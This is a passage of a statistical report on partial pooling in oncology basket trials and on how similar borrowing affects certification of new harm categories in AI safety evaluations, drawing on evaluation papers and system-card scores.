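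Adding the cetuximab group reverses the conclusion. The total becomes 18 of 84, or 21%, and *Frequentist Identification of Effective Baskets via the Generalized Information Criteria* reports a *p*-value of 0.071. The confidence interval for the difference from 15% runs from −1.7 to 14.6 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, the drug would then have failed in every group, even lung cancer and histiocytosis.

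Partial pooling can also give badly wrong results if it is too strong. None of the ten patients in the colorectal basket responded, and without borrowing, the probability that the basket's response rate exceeds 15% is 0.17. In the hierarchical model from the worked example, with the spread σ fixed at 0.5 and the typical response rate set at 35%, the combined rate in the other four vemurafenib-only baskets, that probability rises to 0.90 and the estimated response rate is 24%. With σ at 1.5, the estimate is 9% and the probability returns to 0.17.

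Strong borrowing would have lowered the lung basket's estimate without changing its verdict, whereas it would have put the colorectal verdict in doubt. With σ at 0.5 and a typical rate of 23%, taken from the other four baskets, the lung estimate falls from 42% to 33%, but the probability that the true rate exceeds 15% stays above 0.99.

Published reanalyses, which let the data influence the amount of borrowing between baskets, mostly avoid this error. Kitabayashi, Sato and Hirakawa (2024), in *BUPD*, applied eight methods to the trial. The estimated response rates stayed below 15% for colorectal cancer and above 35% for lung cancer and histiocytosis. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (2019) used a stricter standard of 25% and sorted the baskets into two clusters. One had an average response rate of 8.7% and a 0.08 probability of exceeding 25%, and the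 other had an average of 38.2% and a probability of 0.94.

Colorectal cancer was easy for the methods to handle because its results were so different from the best results. The thyroid basket, with two responders among seven patients, was harder. According to *Frequentist analysis of basket trials with one-sample Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (2023), Hobbs and Landin's multisource exchangeability model gave it a 0.97 probability of reaching a 15% response rate, compared with 0.89 in the separate analysis above. Zhou and colleagues also found that borrowing raised the probability substantially, but not enough to declare the drug effective.

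A little borrowing is enough to produce a change of this size. If the thyroid basket, which had seven patients, borrowed the equivalent of seven more at the 42% response rate of the lung and histiocytosis baskets combined, its probability would rise to 0.98. The investigators had added this basket midway, and its result depended on the method more than any other basket's did, mainly because it was small.

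Other trials support the low estimates for colorectal cancer. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*, a review of treatments for lung cancer with this mutation, lists colorectal response rates of 5% for vemurafenib (21 patients) and, for two similar drugs, 11% for dabrafenib (9 patients) and 0% for encorafenib (18 patients). Hyman and colleagues also say that their colorectal result confirmed an earlier phase 1 study. Investigators therefore had reason to expect a poor response in colorectal cancer before they saw any VE-BASKET results, and a model that treated it as exchangeable with the other cancers would not have used this prior evidence.

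### The tucatinib and trastuzumab trial

The second trial gives the drugs tucatinib and trastuzumab to patients whose solid tumours have an alteration in HER2. It was still running when Daniells and colleagues described it in 2025. Its disease baskets include cervical, uterine and urothelial cancer. It also has two "all other" baskets, one for tumours with extra copies of the HER2 gene and one for those with a HER2 mutation.

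The protocol lets the investigators form a new basket for a disease if enough patients with it enrol in either of these. Daniells and colleagues note that neither this protocol nor VE-BASKET's states explicitly how the analysis of a new basket compares with that of the original ones.

If each basket is analyzed separately, adding one affects only the "all other" basket, which loses patients to it. An AI evaluator could do the same by keeping a mixed category for unusual prompts and splitting off a new category once it has enough prompts of one kind. Setting the required number in advance would prevent the evaluator from splitting off a category because its early answers looked safe. But the mixed category would contain a different set of prompts after the split, so its harm rates before and after wouldn't be comparable.

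### Why so few trials borrow

Sauer and colleagues take their count of 12 trials with dynamic borrowing from a 2026 scoping review by Weru and colleagues. *Basket trials in oncology* (2023), a systematic review, found 41 papers proposing methods for basket trials, all but two of which involved borrowing. It also found 146 actual basket trials, which rarely used these methods.

Part of the explanation is practical. Of nine methods that drop weak baskets and pool the rest, only two came with public software. Some others need long computations. The reviewers also think clinicians need to understand the ideas well enough to discuss them with statisticians while planning a trial. Kitabayashi and colleagues add that EXNEX has ten settings to choose in advance, which makes it hard to find a combination that limits false positives and still improves power. They also think EXNEX offers only limited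 gains in power over the original hierarchical model.

Another reason may be that borrowing often makes little difference to the conclusions. *Basket trials in oncology* reanalysed 12 completed trials using a separate analysis of each basket, Chu and Yuan's calibrated model, and the model averaging of Psioda and colleagues. In the examples it describes, the methods usually led to similar conclusions, although the estimates could differ considerably. In a trial of pembrolizumab with about 20 patients per basket, model averaging estimated a response rate of about 18% in three cancers where the observed rates were 26%, 30% and 33%.

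The reviewers still regard the low uptake as a missed opportunity, and they support this with a simulated drug-development plan. The plan starts with a trial of five baskets of ten patients each, and any cancer that looks promising then gets a randomised trial with 124 patients. Using model averaging in the first trial, rather than analysing each basket separately, made an effective drug more likely to succeed in both trials. It also let more ineffective drugs through the first trial, but most of them failed the second, so the chance that an ineffective drug passed both rose only slightly.

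This is a good argument for borrowing in an early screening trial. In a safety evaluation, its strength depends on whether more testing follows. An evaluator who uses borrowed estimates to decide which categories need more testing can catch mistakes in that second stage. If certification is the last check before release, users may be the first to discover that a category was wrongly certified.

### What FDA says about borrowing

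US regulators have become more explicit about when they would accept borrowing. FDA issued *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* as draft guidance in January 2026 and took comments until 13 March, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Issues Guidance on Modernizing Statistical Methods for Clinical Trials* (2026). Such guidance contains recommendations and generally doesn't create legal duties, even when final.

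FDA accepts that investigators might borrow evidence across diseases that have similar causes and a history of similar responses to drugs, and it gives basket trials as an example. It wants a strong justification for borrowing outside information for a trial's main result, including whether the investigators could do the trial without it. Under the same standard, an evaluator who borrows for the fifth harm category in the running example would have to explain why it wasn't feasible to write 19 more prompts.

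FDA warns against assuming that groups are exchangeable when there is reason to expect them to differ. If a drug is expected to work better in patients whose tumours carry its target, patients with and without the target are not exchangeable. Like Gelman and colleagues, FDA suggests including known causes of difference in the model. A statistician may then be able to treat the remaining differences as exchangeable.

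FDA describes several ways to choose the cut-off for a Bayesian trial and the size of effect that the drug must exceed:

- **Calibration to the type I error rate.** The target is typically a study-wide error rate of 2.5%. FDA thinks calibration may suit complex adaptive designs that don't combine several sources of information, or analyses with a prior that carries little information.
- **Direct interpretation.** If the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, they can take the posterior probability at face value. A probability of 0.98 that the drug works leaves a 0.02 probability that it doesn't, and the question is whether that is small enough.
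- **Weighing the consequences.** The criteria can reflect the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. An evaluator could use the same approach to make false certification count for more than failing to certify a safe category.

The FDA thus doesn't require every borrowing design to meet a fixed type I error rate. It also advises against using the increase in that rate to measure how much a design borrows. One of its reasons is much the same as Friede and Röver's objection to judging a method as if its assumptions were false. Another is that dynamic methods borrow less when the results conflict, which limits the increase in errors.

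The second argument is weak for small groups. In the simulations of added baskets, EXNEX could nearly triple the error rate even though it borrowed dynamically, because 14 patients gave too little evidence of a conflict.

FDA does ask trial sponsors for other safeguards. They should simulate cases in which the new data conflict with the prior, including one in which the drug has no effect, compare the design with simpler alternatives, and show how the results change with more or less borrowing. FDA also says it can help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results to be borrowed. An evaluator who adds a category after finishing the others can do this only if they wrote the borrowing rule before the study began. The guidance has no section on groups that join midway, so the evaluator would have to work out most of that rule themselves.

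### Why these trials cannot provide error rates

We can't count false positives without knowing which baskets the drug doesn't work in, and real trials don't reveal this. *Basket trials in oncology* gives this reason for not estimating error rates or power from its 12 reanalyses. In VE-BASKET, the 95% confidence interval for the thyroid basket runs from 4% to 71%, which includes both the 15% that counted as inactive and the 45% the investigators hoped for. If the drug counts as effective there under one borrowing model but not under another, the trial's data can't show which result is right.

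Later studies can settle some cases, as they largely have for vemurafenib alone in colorectal cancer. But Hyman and colleagues warn that more definitive data may never arrive for many of the rarer diseases, where investigators most want to borrow evidence.

Even if the true rates were known, there would be too few trials to distinguish an error rate of 13% from one of 10%. That takes about 670 baskets in which the drug doesn't work, assuming 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level, and Weru and colleagues found only 12 trials that borrowed at all. The published record is also incomplete. Of the 32 completed trials in *Basket trials in oncology*, eight reported only a pooled response rate, one reported results for only some cancers, and three had no public results.

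Evaluators of AI models can check their verdicts more easily, provided the model is still available. If they certified a category on 40 prompts with the help of borrowed evidence, they can write several hundred more prompts and test whether the certification was right.

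## Hierarchical models applied to AI evaluations

Evaluators of AI systems use hierarchical models because, as in clinical trials, some groups are small and more data can be expensive. A single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Most work with these models aims to estimate scores more accurately, but a safety evaluator also needs to know how often a verdict based on those estimates will be wrong.

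### Nested groups

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published *HiBayES*, a general framework with free software (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It treats evaluation results as nested. Repeated attempts belong to an item, items to a subdomain (such as one coding benchmark), and subdomains to a domain (such as coding). The estimate for each subdomain borrows evidence mostly from other subdomains in the same domain, and a little from other domains.

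They illustrate the framework with three analyses:

- **One model, two domains.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated accuracies were 47% and 84%, close to the raw scores. The model puts overall performance midway between the two, whereas a simple average over questions would be about 78% because there are so many more reasoning questions.
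- **Two models, four benchmarks.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered between 257 and 3,498 questions per benchmark. The hierarchical model found much the same differences as conventional *t*-tests.
- **Four models on agent tasks.** The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning generally helped, except for OpenAI's o1 on hard tasks.

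Luettgau and colleagues say the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but these analyses don't test that. The first two have hundreds or thousands of questions per group. The third has about ten attempts per task, but 11,650 attempts in total. The true scores are unknown in all three, so nobody can measure the error. Drawing mostly on other groups may well make a small group's estimate stable, but not necessarily accurate.

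The priors are also a concern for anyone reusing the software for safety verdicts. In the first two analyses, the spread between groups has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which Luettgau and colleagues call mildly informative. The data override this prior when there are thousands of questions, but not when there are 40 prompts. In the earlier worked example, four existing categories each had four harmful responses in 200, the tolerance was 10% and the cut-off was 0.95. With this prior on σ and a flat prior on μ, a new category with eight harmful responses in 40 (20%) has a 0.97 probability of being below the tolerance, so the evaluator would certify it.

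Their rule for declaring two scores equivalent is also risky when one group is small. The rule calls two scores equivalent if the narrower 95% interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A category tested on fewer prompts usually has a wider interval, which makes it easier to declare equivalent. In the report's first example, the four older categories had eight harmful responses in 800 prompts, which gives an interval of about 0.5% to 1.9%. The new category had none in 40, which gives 0% to 7%. By this rule the harm rates are equivalent, although the new category's rate could be above the 5% tolerance.

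### Why similar prompts carry less information

Suppose an evaluator writes ten paraphrases of one request for a dangerous recipe. If the model refuses the first, it will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine add little information about how it would handle a different request. Repeated attempts at one task have the same problem. On most GAIA tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so ten attempts at one task gave much less information than single attempts at ten tasks. Luettgau and colleagues dealt with this by letting the success probability vary between observations, which fitted the data better.

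Kaur's correction for paraphrases requires the evaluator to know which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, estimate the groups instead:

1. A small language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings.
2. For any given number of clusters, an algorithm groups the prompts with the most similar embeddings.
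3. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, which has a flat prior. Clusters don't borrow from each other.
4. The analysis averages over many possible numbers of clusters, giving more weight to those that explain the results better.
5. The overall rate is a simple average over clusters, so 20 paraphrases count no more than one unusual prompt.

They tested this on four kinds of attack from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered every prompt 25 times. The mean absolute error on held-out results was 4% to 73% lower than with methods that ignored the clusters. The largest reduction was for prompts that ask for terminal control codes, and the smallest was for instructions hidden in translation tasks.

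The correction can change how two models compare. For the control-code attack, the raw success rates were 31% against Mamba and 21% against Pythia, which made Pythia look clearly safer, but after clustering the rates were 26% and 24%.

The held-out results are a fairly easy test, because Llewellyn and colleagues split the data so that prompts from the same hand-labelled cluster appeared in both parts. The errors therefore apply to new prompts of a familiar kind, not to new kinds of attack. They also didn't check how often the intervals contain the true rate. For Mamba and the control codes, the interval ran from 24% to 28%, but the same model gave an estimate of 20% with the hand-labelled clusters. The interval is narrow partly because it describes the average over the clusters in this benchmark, and it doesn't account for clusters that nobody thought to include.

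Ignoring the clusters overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The 40 prompts in the new harm category would therefore be equivalent to about 7 to 31 independent prompts. With 7 independent prompts, a category with a 5% harm rate has a 70% chance of producing no harmful responses, compared with 13% for 40. At a factor of 5.6, a separate certificate would require about 330 prompts instead of 59.

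Correcting for similar prompts also makes the model borrow more from the other categories, because it treats the new category's own data as less precise. In the worked example with σ fixed at 0.5, four harmful responses in 40 gave an estimated harm rate of 4.4%. If the prompts overlap enough to divide the information by 5.6, the estimate falls to 2.5%. The correction is accurate, but it makes the verdict depend even more on whether the categories are really alike, so an evaluator in this position needs more varied prompts.

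### Choosing which categories can borrow

An evaluator can also limit borrowing by deciding in advance which categories are related. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a model that lets subdomains borrow within a domain but treats the domains as independent. The paper's reasoning is that coding in Python and C++ draws on shared skills, while coding and law mostly don't, so a failure in coding is little evidence about law.

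Within a domain, the success rates come from a shared beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν. Written for harm rates, with μ and ν known, the estimate for a category with *y* harmful responses in *n* prompts is

(*y* + μν) / (*n* + ν).

The category in effect borrows ν prompts with the domain's average harm rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues don't expect anyone to know μ and ν, so they put priors on both. They also use a range of priors instead of a single one, and report the highest and lowest results.

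In one of their illustrations, an assessor's confidence in the domain average, ν, is worth between 30 and 100 observations. If a new category with four harmful responses in 40 joins a domain with an average harm rate of 2%, its estimated harm rate is 6.6% when ν is 30 and 4.3% when ν is 100. With a 5% tolerance, the category fails in the first case and passes in the second, so the verdict depends on an assumption that the evaluator can't easily check.

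Reporting results for the whole range of priors makes this visible. A cautious evaluator could require a category to pass under every prior before certifying it. In the earlier example in this report, the new category's probability of being below the tolerance ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 under four reasonable priors, so it would fail this rule. The rule helps only if the range includes priors with little borrowing, because otherwise all the results can be wrong in the same direction.

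The division into domains matters even more for harm categories. If an evaluator puts a new category in its own domain, the category borrows no evidence and needs 59 clean prompts, as it would in a separate analysis. If the category joins an existing domain, results from the other categories there can help it pass. An evaluator might group chemical and biological weapons together and keep both apart from financial advice. Results on financial advice would then have no effect on the weapons categories, so good results there couldn't hide a weapons problem.

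But categories that look related can differ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put two reading-comprehension benchmarks in the same domain. Three of their four models had scores on the two benchmarks within seven percentage points of each other, but GPT-4o scored 91% on one and 55% on the other. The low score may partly reflect the test setup, but an evaluator who had grouped the benchmarks based on the other models' scores would have expected GPT-4o to do about equally well on both. If one round of safety training affects all the domains, though, treating them as independent throws away useful evidence and makes the overall result look more certain than it is. Users who doubt that two domains are independent can group them under a larger domain.

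To measure accuracy, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with four subdomains and a true overall success rate of 58.6%. The table shows the error in the overall estimate for the smaller samples (100 to 1,000 tasks per subdomain) when the analysis used the correct subdomain weights.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis, flat priors | 0.78 |
| Separate analysis, priors centred on the true rates | 0.64 |
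| HiBayES | 1.10 |
| HIP-LLM, across its range of priors | 0.44 to 1.22 |

Borrowing didn't improve the estimate here. The differences are too small to rank the methods, since the 90% intervals are five to seven percentage points wide. The results for larger samples are harder to trust because, in two of the three settings, HIP-LLM's posterior medians lie outside its own 90% intervals, which is impossible. All these errors are for the overall rate, where overestimating one subdomain can offset underestimating another.

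### Borrowing through predictions

Survey statisticians have long used small area estimation to estimate figures such as the poverty rate in counties where they interviewed only a few people. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply this method to AI scores broken down by type of task or conversation.

Prediction-powered smoothing has two stages. The first improves each group's separate estimate by using a prediction that is available for every item. For instance, an AI judge might grade 1,000 responses while people grade only 40 of them. The analyst takes the judge's average over all 1,000 and subtracts its average error on the 40. A tuning step reduces the influence of a poor predictor.

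The second stage is partial pooling, which uses the same kind of weighted average as the basic hierarchical model. It moves each group's estimate towards a value predicted for that group, for instance from the judge's average score in the group, instead of towards a common mean. An extended version also lets groups borrow more evidence from their neighbours in a taxonomy.

Kawano and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew every answer. The first data set had 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types, all answered by Microsoft's phi-4 model. They sampled 10% of the questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated this 100 times. With the difficulty of each question for earlier models as the predictor, the typical errors were:

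| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 8.2 |
| First stage only | 7.4 |
| Both stages | 6.1 |
| Both stages, with the taxonomy | 5.9 |

Pooling without any predictor barely improved on the separate estimates. Most of the gain came from information about the individual task types, so an older model version's results in the new harm category may be more useful to evaluators than the current version's results in other categories. The older results would still mislead them if the latest round of training had caused the problem.

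The second data set had 68,371 responses that users rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups by model and conversation type. With about 108 ratings per group, the typical error was 2.5 points for separate estimates and 1.5 for the best smoothed ones. Adding the taxonomy improved the estimates when an AI judge was the only predictor, but made them worse when the predictors also included features of the conversation. An evaluator therefore needs a way to choose between versions without knowing the true scores.

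Kawano and colleagues do this with a form of cross-validation. They randomly split each group's graded items into five parts, fit the model to four, and compare its estimate with the separate estimate from the fifth. The fifth part is small, so its estimate is noisy, and a simple comparison counts that noise as model error. Their score subtracts an estimate of this noise and also corrects for the error that all five parts share because they come from one sample. At the same labelling budget, the corrected score estimated the chosen method's error at 1.07 times its true value, while ordinary cross-validation estimated it at four times. Both scores led to about equally good choices of method, so the correction mainly helps an analyst judge whether the estimates are good enough to use.

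On the benchmark data, the study's 95% intervals contained the true score between 93% and 95% of the time. These figures are averages over the 34 task types, so coverage could be much lower for a single type. For example, 95% coverage for 33 types and 61% for the other would average 94%. Coverage is most likely to fall short for the groups that differ most from their predicted values, which in a safety evaluation include the unexpectedly harmful categories.

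The method needs care when harms are rare. It assumes that the error in each group's own estimate is roughly normal, and Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is least accurate for the smallest groups. If a category has no harmful responses and no predictor, the usual formula also gives its estimate a variance of zero. The model would then treat the 0% harm rate as exact, unless the evaluator adjusted the variance first.

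The graded items must also be a random sample. In one simulation by Kawano and colleagues, responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the sample. The estimates stayed biased no matter how many ratings the researchers added, and the intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Many safety prompts come from user complaints or from testers looking for weaknesses, so they aren't a random sample of what users ask. A harm rate measured on such prompts applies only to that prompt set, and smoothing won't turn it into a rate for ordinary use.

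### Refusal rates and adaptive testing

The methods so far usually estimate an average. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues, also estimates the worst result. One of its four tests uses 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Kher, Wu and colleagues sent each request to GPT-4o mini repeatedly and estimated a separate refusal rate for each, with no borrowing between requests.

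The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time. But there was a 0.9 probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, in which case anyone who sent that request would almost always get a harmful answer. An average refusal rate would hide this. A hierarchical model could too if there were only a few attempts per request, because it would pull the estimated refusal rate for the worst request up towards the others. Kher and colleagues suggest borrowing evidence between requests as future work. For safety testing, it would be sensible to keep the separate estimates as well.

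They also use an algorithm that, after each response, picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a chosen pass rate. This required 43% to 44% fewer responses on the two agent benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, it didn't reduce the number of responses when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, because most requests were close enough to the threshold to need many attempts. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it required 54% to 84% fewer responses.

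An evaluator could use the same idea to send more prompts to a doubtful harm category. Kher and colleagues point out that the posterior stays valid when earlier results determine what to test next. This holds if the model and prior are right, but a valid posterior doesn't guarantee a low rate of false certification at a particular harm rate. Suppose an evaluator analyses one category with a flat prior, a 5% tolerance and a cut-off of 0.95. If the category's harm rate is exactly 5%, the evaluator will falsely certify it about 2.6% of the time with a single check after 200 prompts, but about 12% of the time by checking after every response and stopping as soon as the category passes. An evaluator who wants to stop early has to include the stopping rule when calibrating the cut-off.

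### Average accuracy and the worst category

The five studies measured different things, and few of their measurements concern verdicts.

| Study | What borrows | Estimation error | Interval coverage | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Items, subdomains and domains | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Llewellyn and colleagues | Prompts within a cluster | On held-out results | Not measured | Not measured |
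| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | Subdomains within a domain | For the overall rate, in simulation | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kawano and colleagues | Task or conversation types | Against known scores | Averaged over groups | Not measured |
| Kher and colleagues | Nothing | Against estimates from all the responses | Only for scores with several grades | Only for which of two systems is better |

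None of these papers calibrates a rule for certifying a category, and none adds a category during the study. Two come close to addressing the problem of adding categories midway in their plans for future work. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing what an evaluation reveals about a model and using it as the prior for new benchmarks. Kawano and colleagues note that their model can predict the score of a group with no graded items, but they leave open when such a prediction is reliable.

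Improving average accuracy doesn't limit the error in the worst category, and can even increase it. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 2% in eleven categories and 10% in a twelfth, and an evaluator sends 40 prompts in each. The evaluator could estimate each category separately, or could combine each estimate with the overall average, giving the average a weight of three quarters.

| | Separate estimates | Partly pooled estimates |
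|---|---|---|
| Typical error over all twelve categories | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Typical error in the unsafe category | 4.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Average estimate for the unsafe category | 10% | 4.5% |

Pooling improves accuracy by about a quarter on the usual measure, but it also brings the average estimate for the unsafe category below a 5% tolerance. To find out how often a borrowing model would certify an unsafe category as safe, an evaluator has to simulate that case and count the false certifications, as Daniells and colleagues did for new baskets.

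## How deployed models score on old and new harm categories

Borrowing assumes that harm categories are exchangeable, or at least that an evaluator can tell which ones are. Evaluators can check this assumption against published scores. Developers report results by category in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, and sometimes add categories.

### Two categories added in October 2025

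The clearest case is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress and created two tests to go with the update. One covers unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. The other, on mental health, covers conversations in which a user may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both tests on the updated model and on the earlier version from August 15.

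Each score is the share of responses that didn't break OpenAI's policies, according to an automatic grader. A score of 0.800 therefore means a 20% harm rate on that test.

| Category | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.906 | 0.959 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
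| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Sexual exploitation | 0.785 | 0.910 |
| Illicit and violent | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 0.720 | 0.800 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| **Emotional reliance (new)** | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| **Mental health (new)** | 0.273 | 0.926 |

In August, both new categories scored below all eleven older ones. An evaluator predicting the harm rate for mental health from the older categories would have expected about 18%, but the measured rate was 73%.

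In October, emotional reliance had the best score of all 13 categories and mental health had the fourth best. The older categories mostly kept their order between the two months, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 means an identical order). Including the two new categories lowers the correlation to 0.25.

### Why a new category is likely to differ

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it means the new categories weren't exchangeable with the older ones. The August scores resemble the simulated trials in which the drug failed only in the new basket. In those trials, borrowing tripled the error rate under the usual calibration.

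A developer that knows about a weakness can train the model to fix it. An evaluator who borrowed evidence from the older categories in October would have made the opposite mistake, underestimating how well the model handled emotional reliance. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the developer has already trained the model on a new category, rather than assume that new categories are always worse.

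The way OpenAI chose the prompts also lowered the August scores. If two models each fail on 10% of prompts and their failures are unrelated, the second model will pass about 90% of a test made from the first model's failures without being any safer overall. The older tests also consist of hard cases, but the August model may have had an advantage on them if OpenAI wrote them around the failures of earlier models.

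Evidence from ordinary use suggests a real improvement, but a smaller one than on the tests. On the tests, harmful responses fell by 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that undesired responses in recent traffic fell by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance.

None of these scores is a harm rate for ordinary use, because the test conversations are much harder than typical ones. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of outputs in representative traffic would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs.

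### What borrowing would have done to the August scores

In August, the standard deviation (σ) of the log-odds across the eleven older categories was 0.59. If new categories came from the same distribution, about one in 60 would be as bad as emotional reliance and about one in 900 as bad as mental health. These two categories were added together, and including them raises σ to 0.95.

Borrowing evidence from the older categories wouldn't have hidden either failure, because OpenAI used more than 1,000 conversations in each new test. With that many conversations, a hierarchical model that used the older categories' mean and spread would change the estimates by less than one percentage point.

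Borrowing changes the estimates much more when samples are smaller. If 29 of 40 mental health responses had been harmful, the same model would have lowered the estimate from 73% to 58%, which is still clearly worse than any older category. If the sample had been only ten responses, seven of them harmful, the estimate would have been 37%, close to the 35% for threatening harassment. For emotional reliance, five harmful responses out of ten would have produced an unremarkable estimate of 30%. A failure this severe is hard to miss with 40 prompts, but borrowing could easily hide a milder one.

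### New categories in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to an earlier system card, introduced six categories for users under 18. Several of these cover the same harms as existing tests but apply stricter standards for teenagers. The table compares the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default model, with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that replaced it.

| Under-18 category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
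|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| *Range of the eight adult categories* | 0.827–0.987 | 0.765–0.997 |

For the June model, four of the six new categories scored within the range of the adult categories, and two scored well below it. For its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, all six scored within the range. New categories are therefore not always outliers, and a category can be an outlier for one model but not the next.

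A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains again in the weakest ones, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. The protections for teenagers that OpenAI built into Astra's later training may have contributed to these gains, but these two categories also had the most room to improve.

Across the two additions, four of the eight new categories scored lower than every older category on the model in use before the tests appeared. This happens to match the 50% prior probability that EXNEX usually gives to a group not being exchangeable with the others, but eight categories from one developer are too few to justify that prior.

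Old categories can change places too. The Astra card reports how often models resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards:

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

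Cybersecurity went from the best-scoring category to the worst, even though its score rose by more than 30 points. Attackers generated these prompts to defeat earlier models, so selection partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, as it does for the August GPT-5 model.

A single category can also get worse while the overall score barely moves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to illegal substances. If all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, the score in that area would have to drop by at least 13 points to account for more than half of the 1.67-point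 gap. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic, which deliberately graded strictly, counted these responses as failures.

### How large the spread is

These scores provide rough values for σ, which an evaluator with only four or five categories can hardly estimate.

| Model and tests | Categories | σ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025, older categories | 11 | 0.59 |
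| GPT-5, August 2025, all categories | 13 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5, October 2025, all categories | 13 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026, under-18 categories | 6 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, jailbreaks | 5 | 1.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks | 5 | 0.73 |

Sampling noise inflates all of these values somewhat, and the spread may differ on easier prompts, but they are still useful for judging priors. In the worked example with four harmful responses in 40, the verdict changed at a σ of about 0.65, so the evaluator would certify the category using the first value in the table but not using any of the others.

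A half-normal prior with scale 1 has a median of 0.67, which fits these values fairly well. Luettgau and colleagues used a scale of 0.1 for coding and reasoning benchmarks, which puts 99.7% of the prior's probability below 0.3, half the smallest value in the table.

### What a category score depends on

Some of the spread across categories comes from the tests rather than the deployed model. Anthropic grades each long conversation by rules specific to its risk area and warns against comparing scores across categories, but fitting a hierarchical model involves that comparison. If one category has a stricter grader than another, their harm rates will differ even if the deployed model behaves equally safely in both.

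Different tests of the same harm can also give different results. OpenAI has four self-harm tests that cover both GPT-5.5 Instant (June) and GPT-5.6 Sol. From the first model to the second, scores fell slightly on the standard test (0.937 to 0.934) and on a test with images (0.938 to 0.923), but rose on the under-18 test (0.977 to 0.987). On simulated long conversations with an adversarial user, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a drop OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses in its experiments with live users. Anthropic's child safety results differ even more, with 99.9% harmless responses to single requests but appropriate behaviour in only 84% of long conversations, again without a system prompt.

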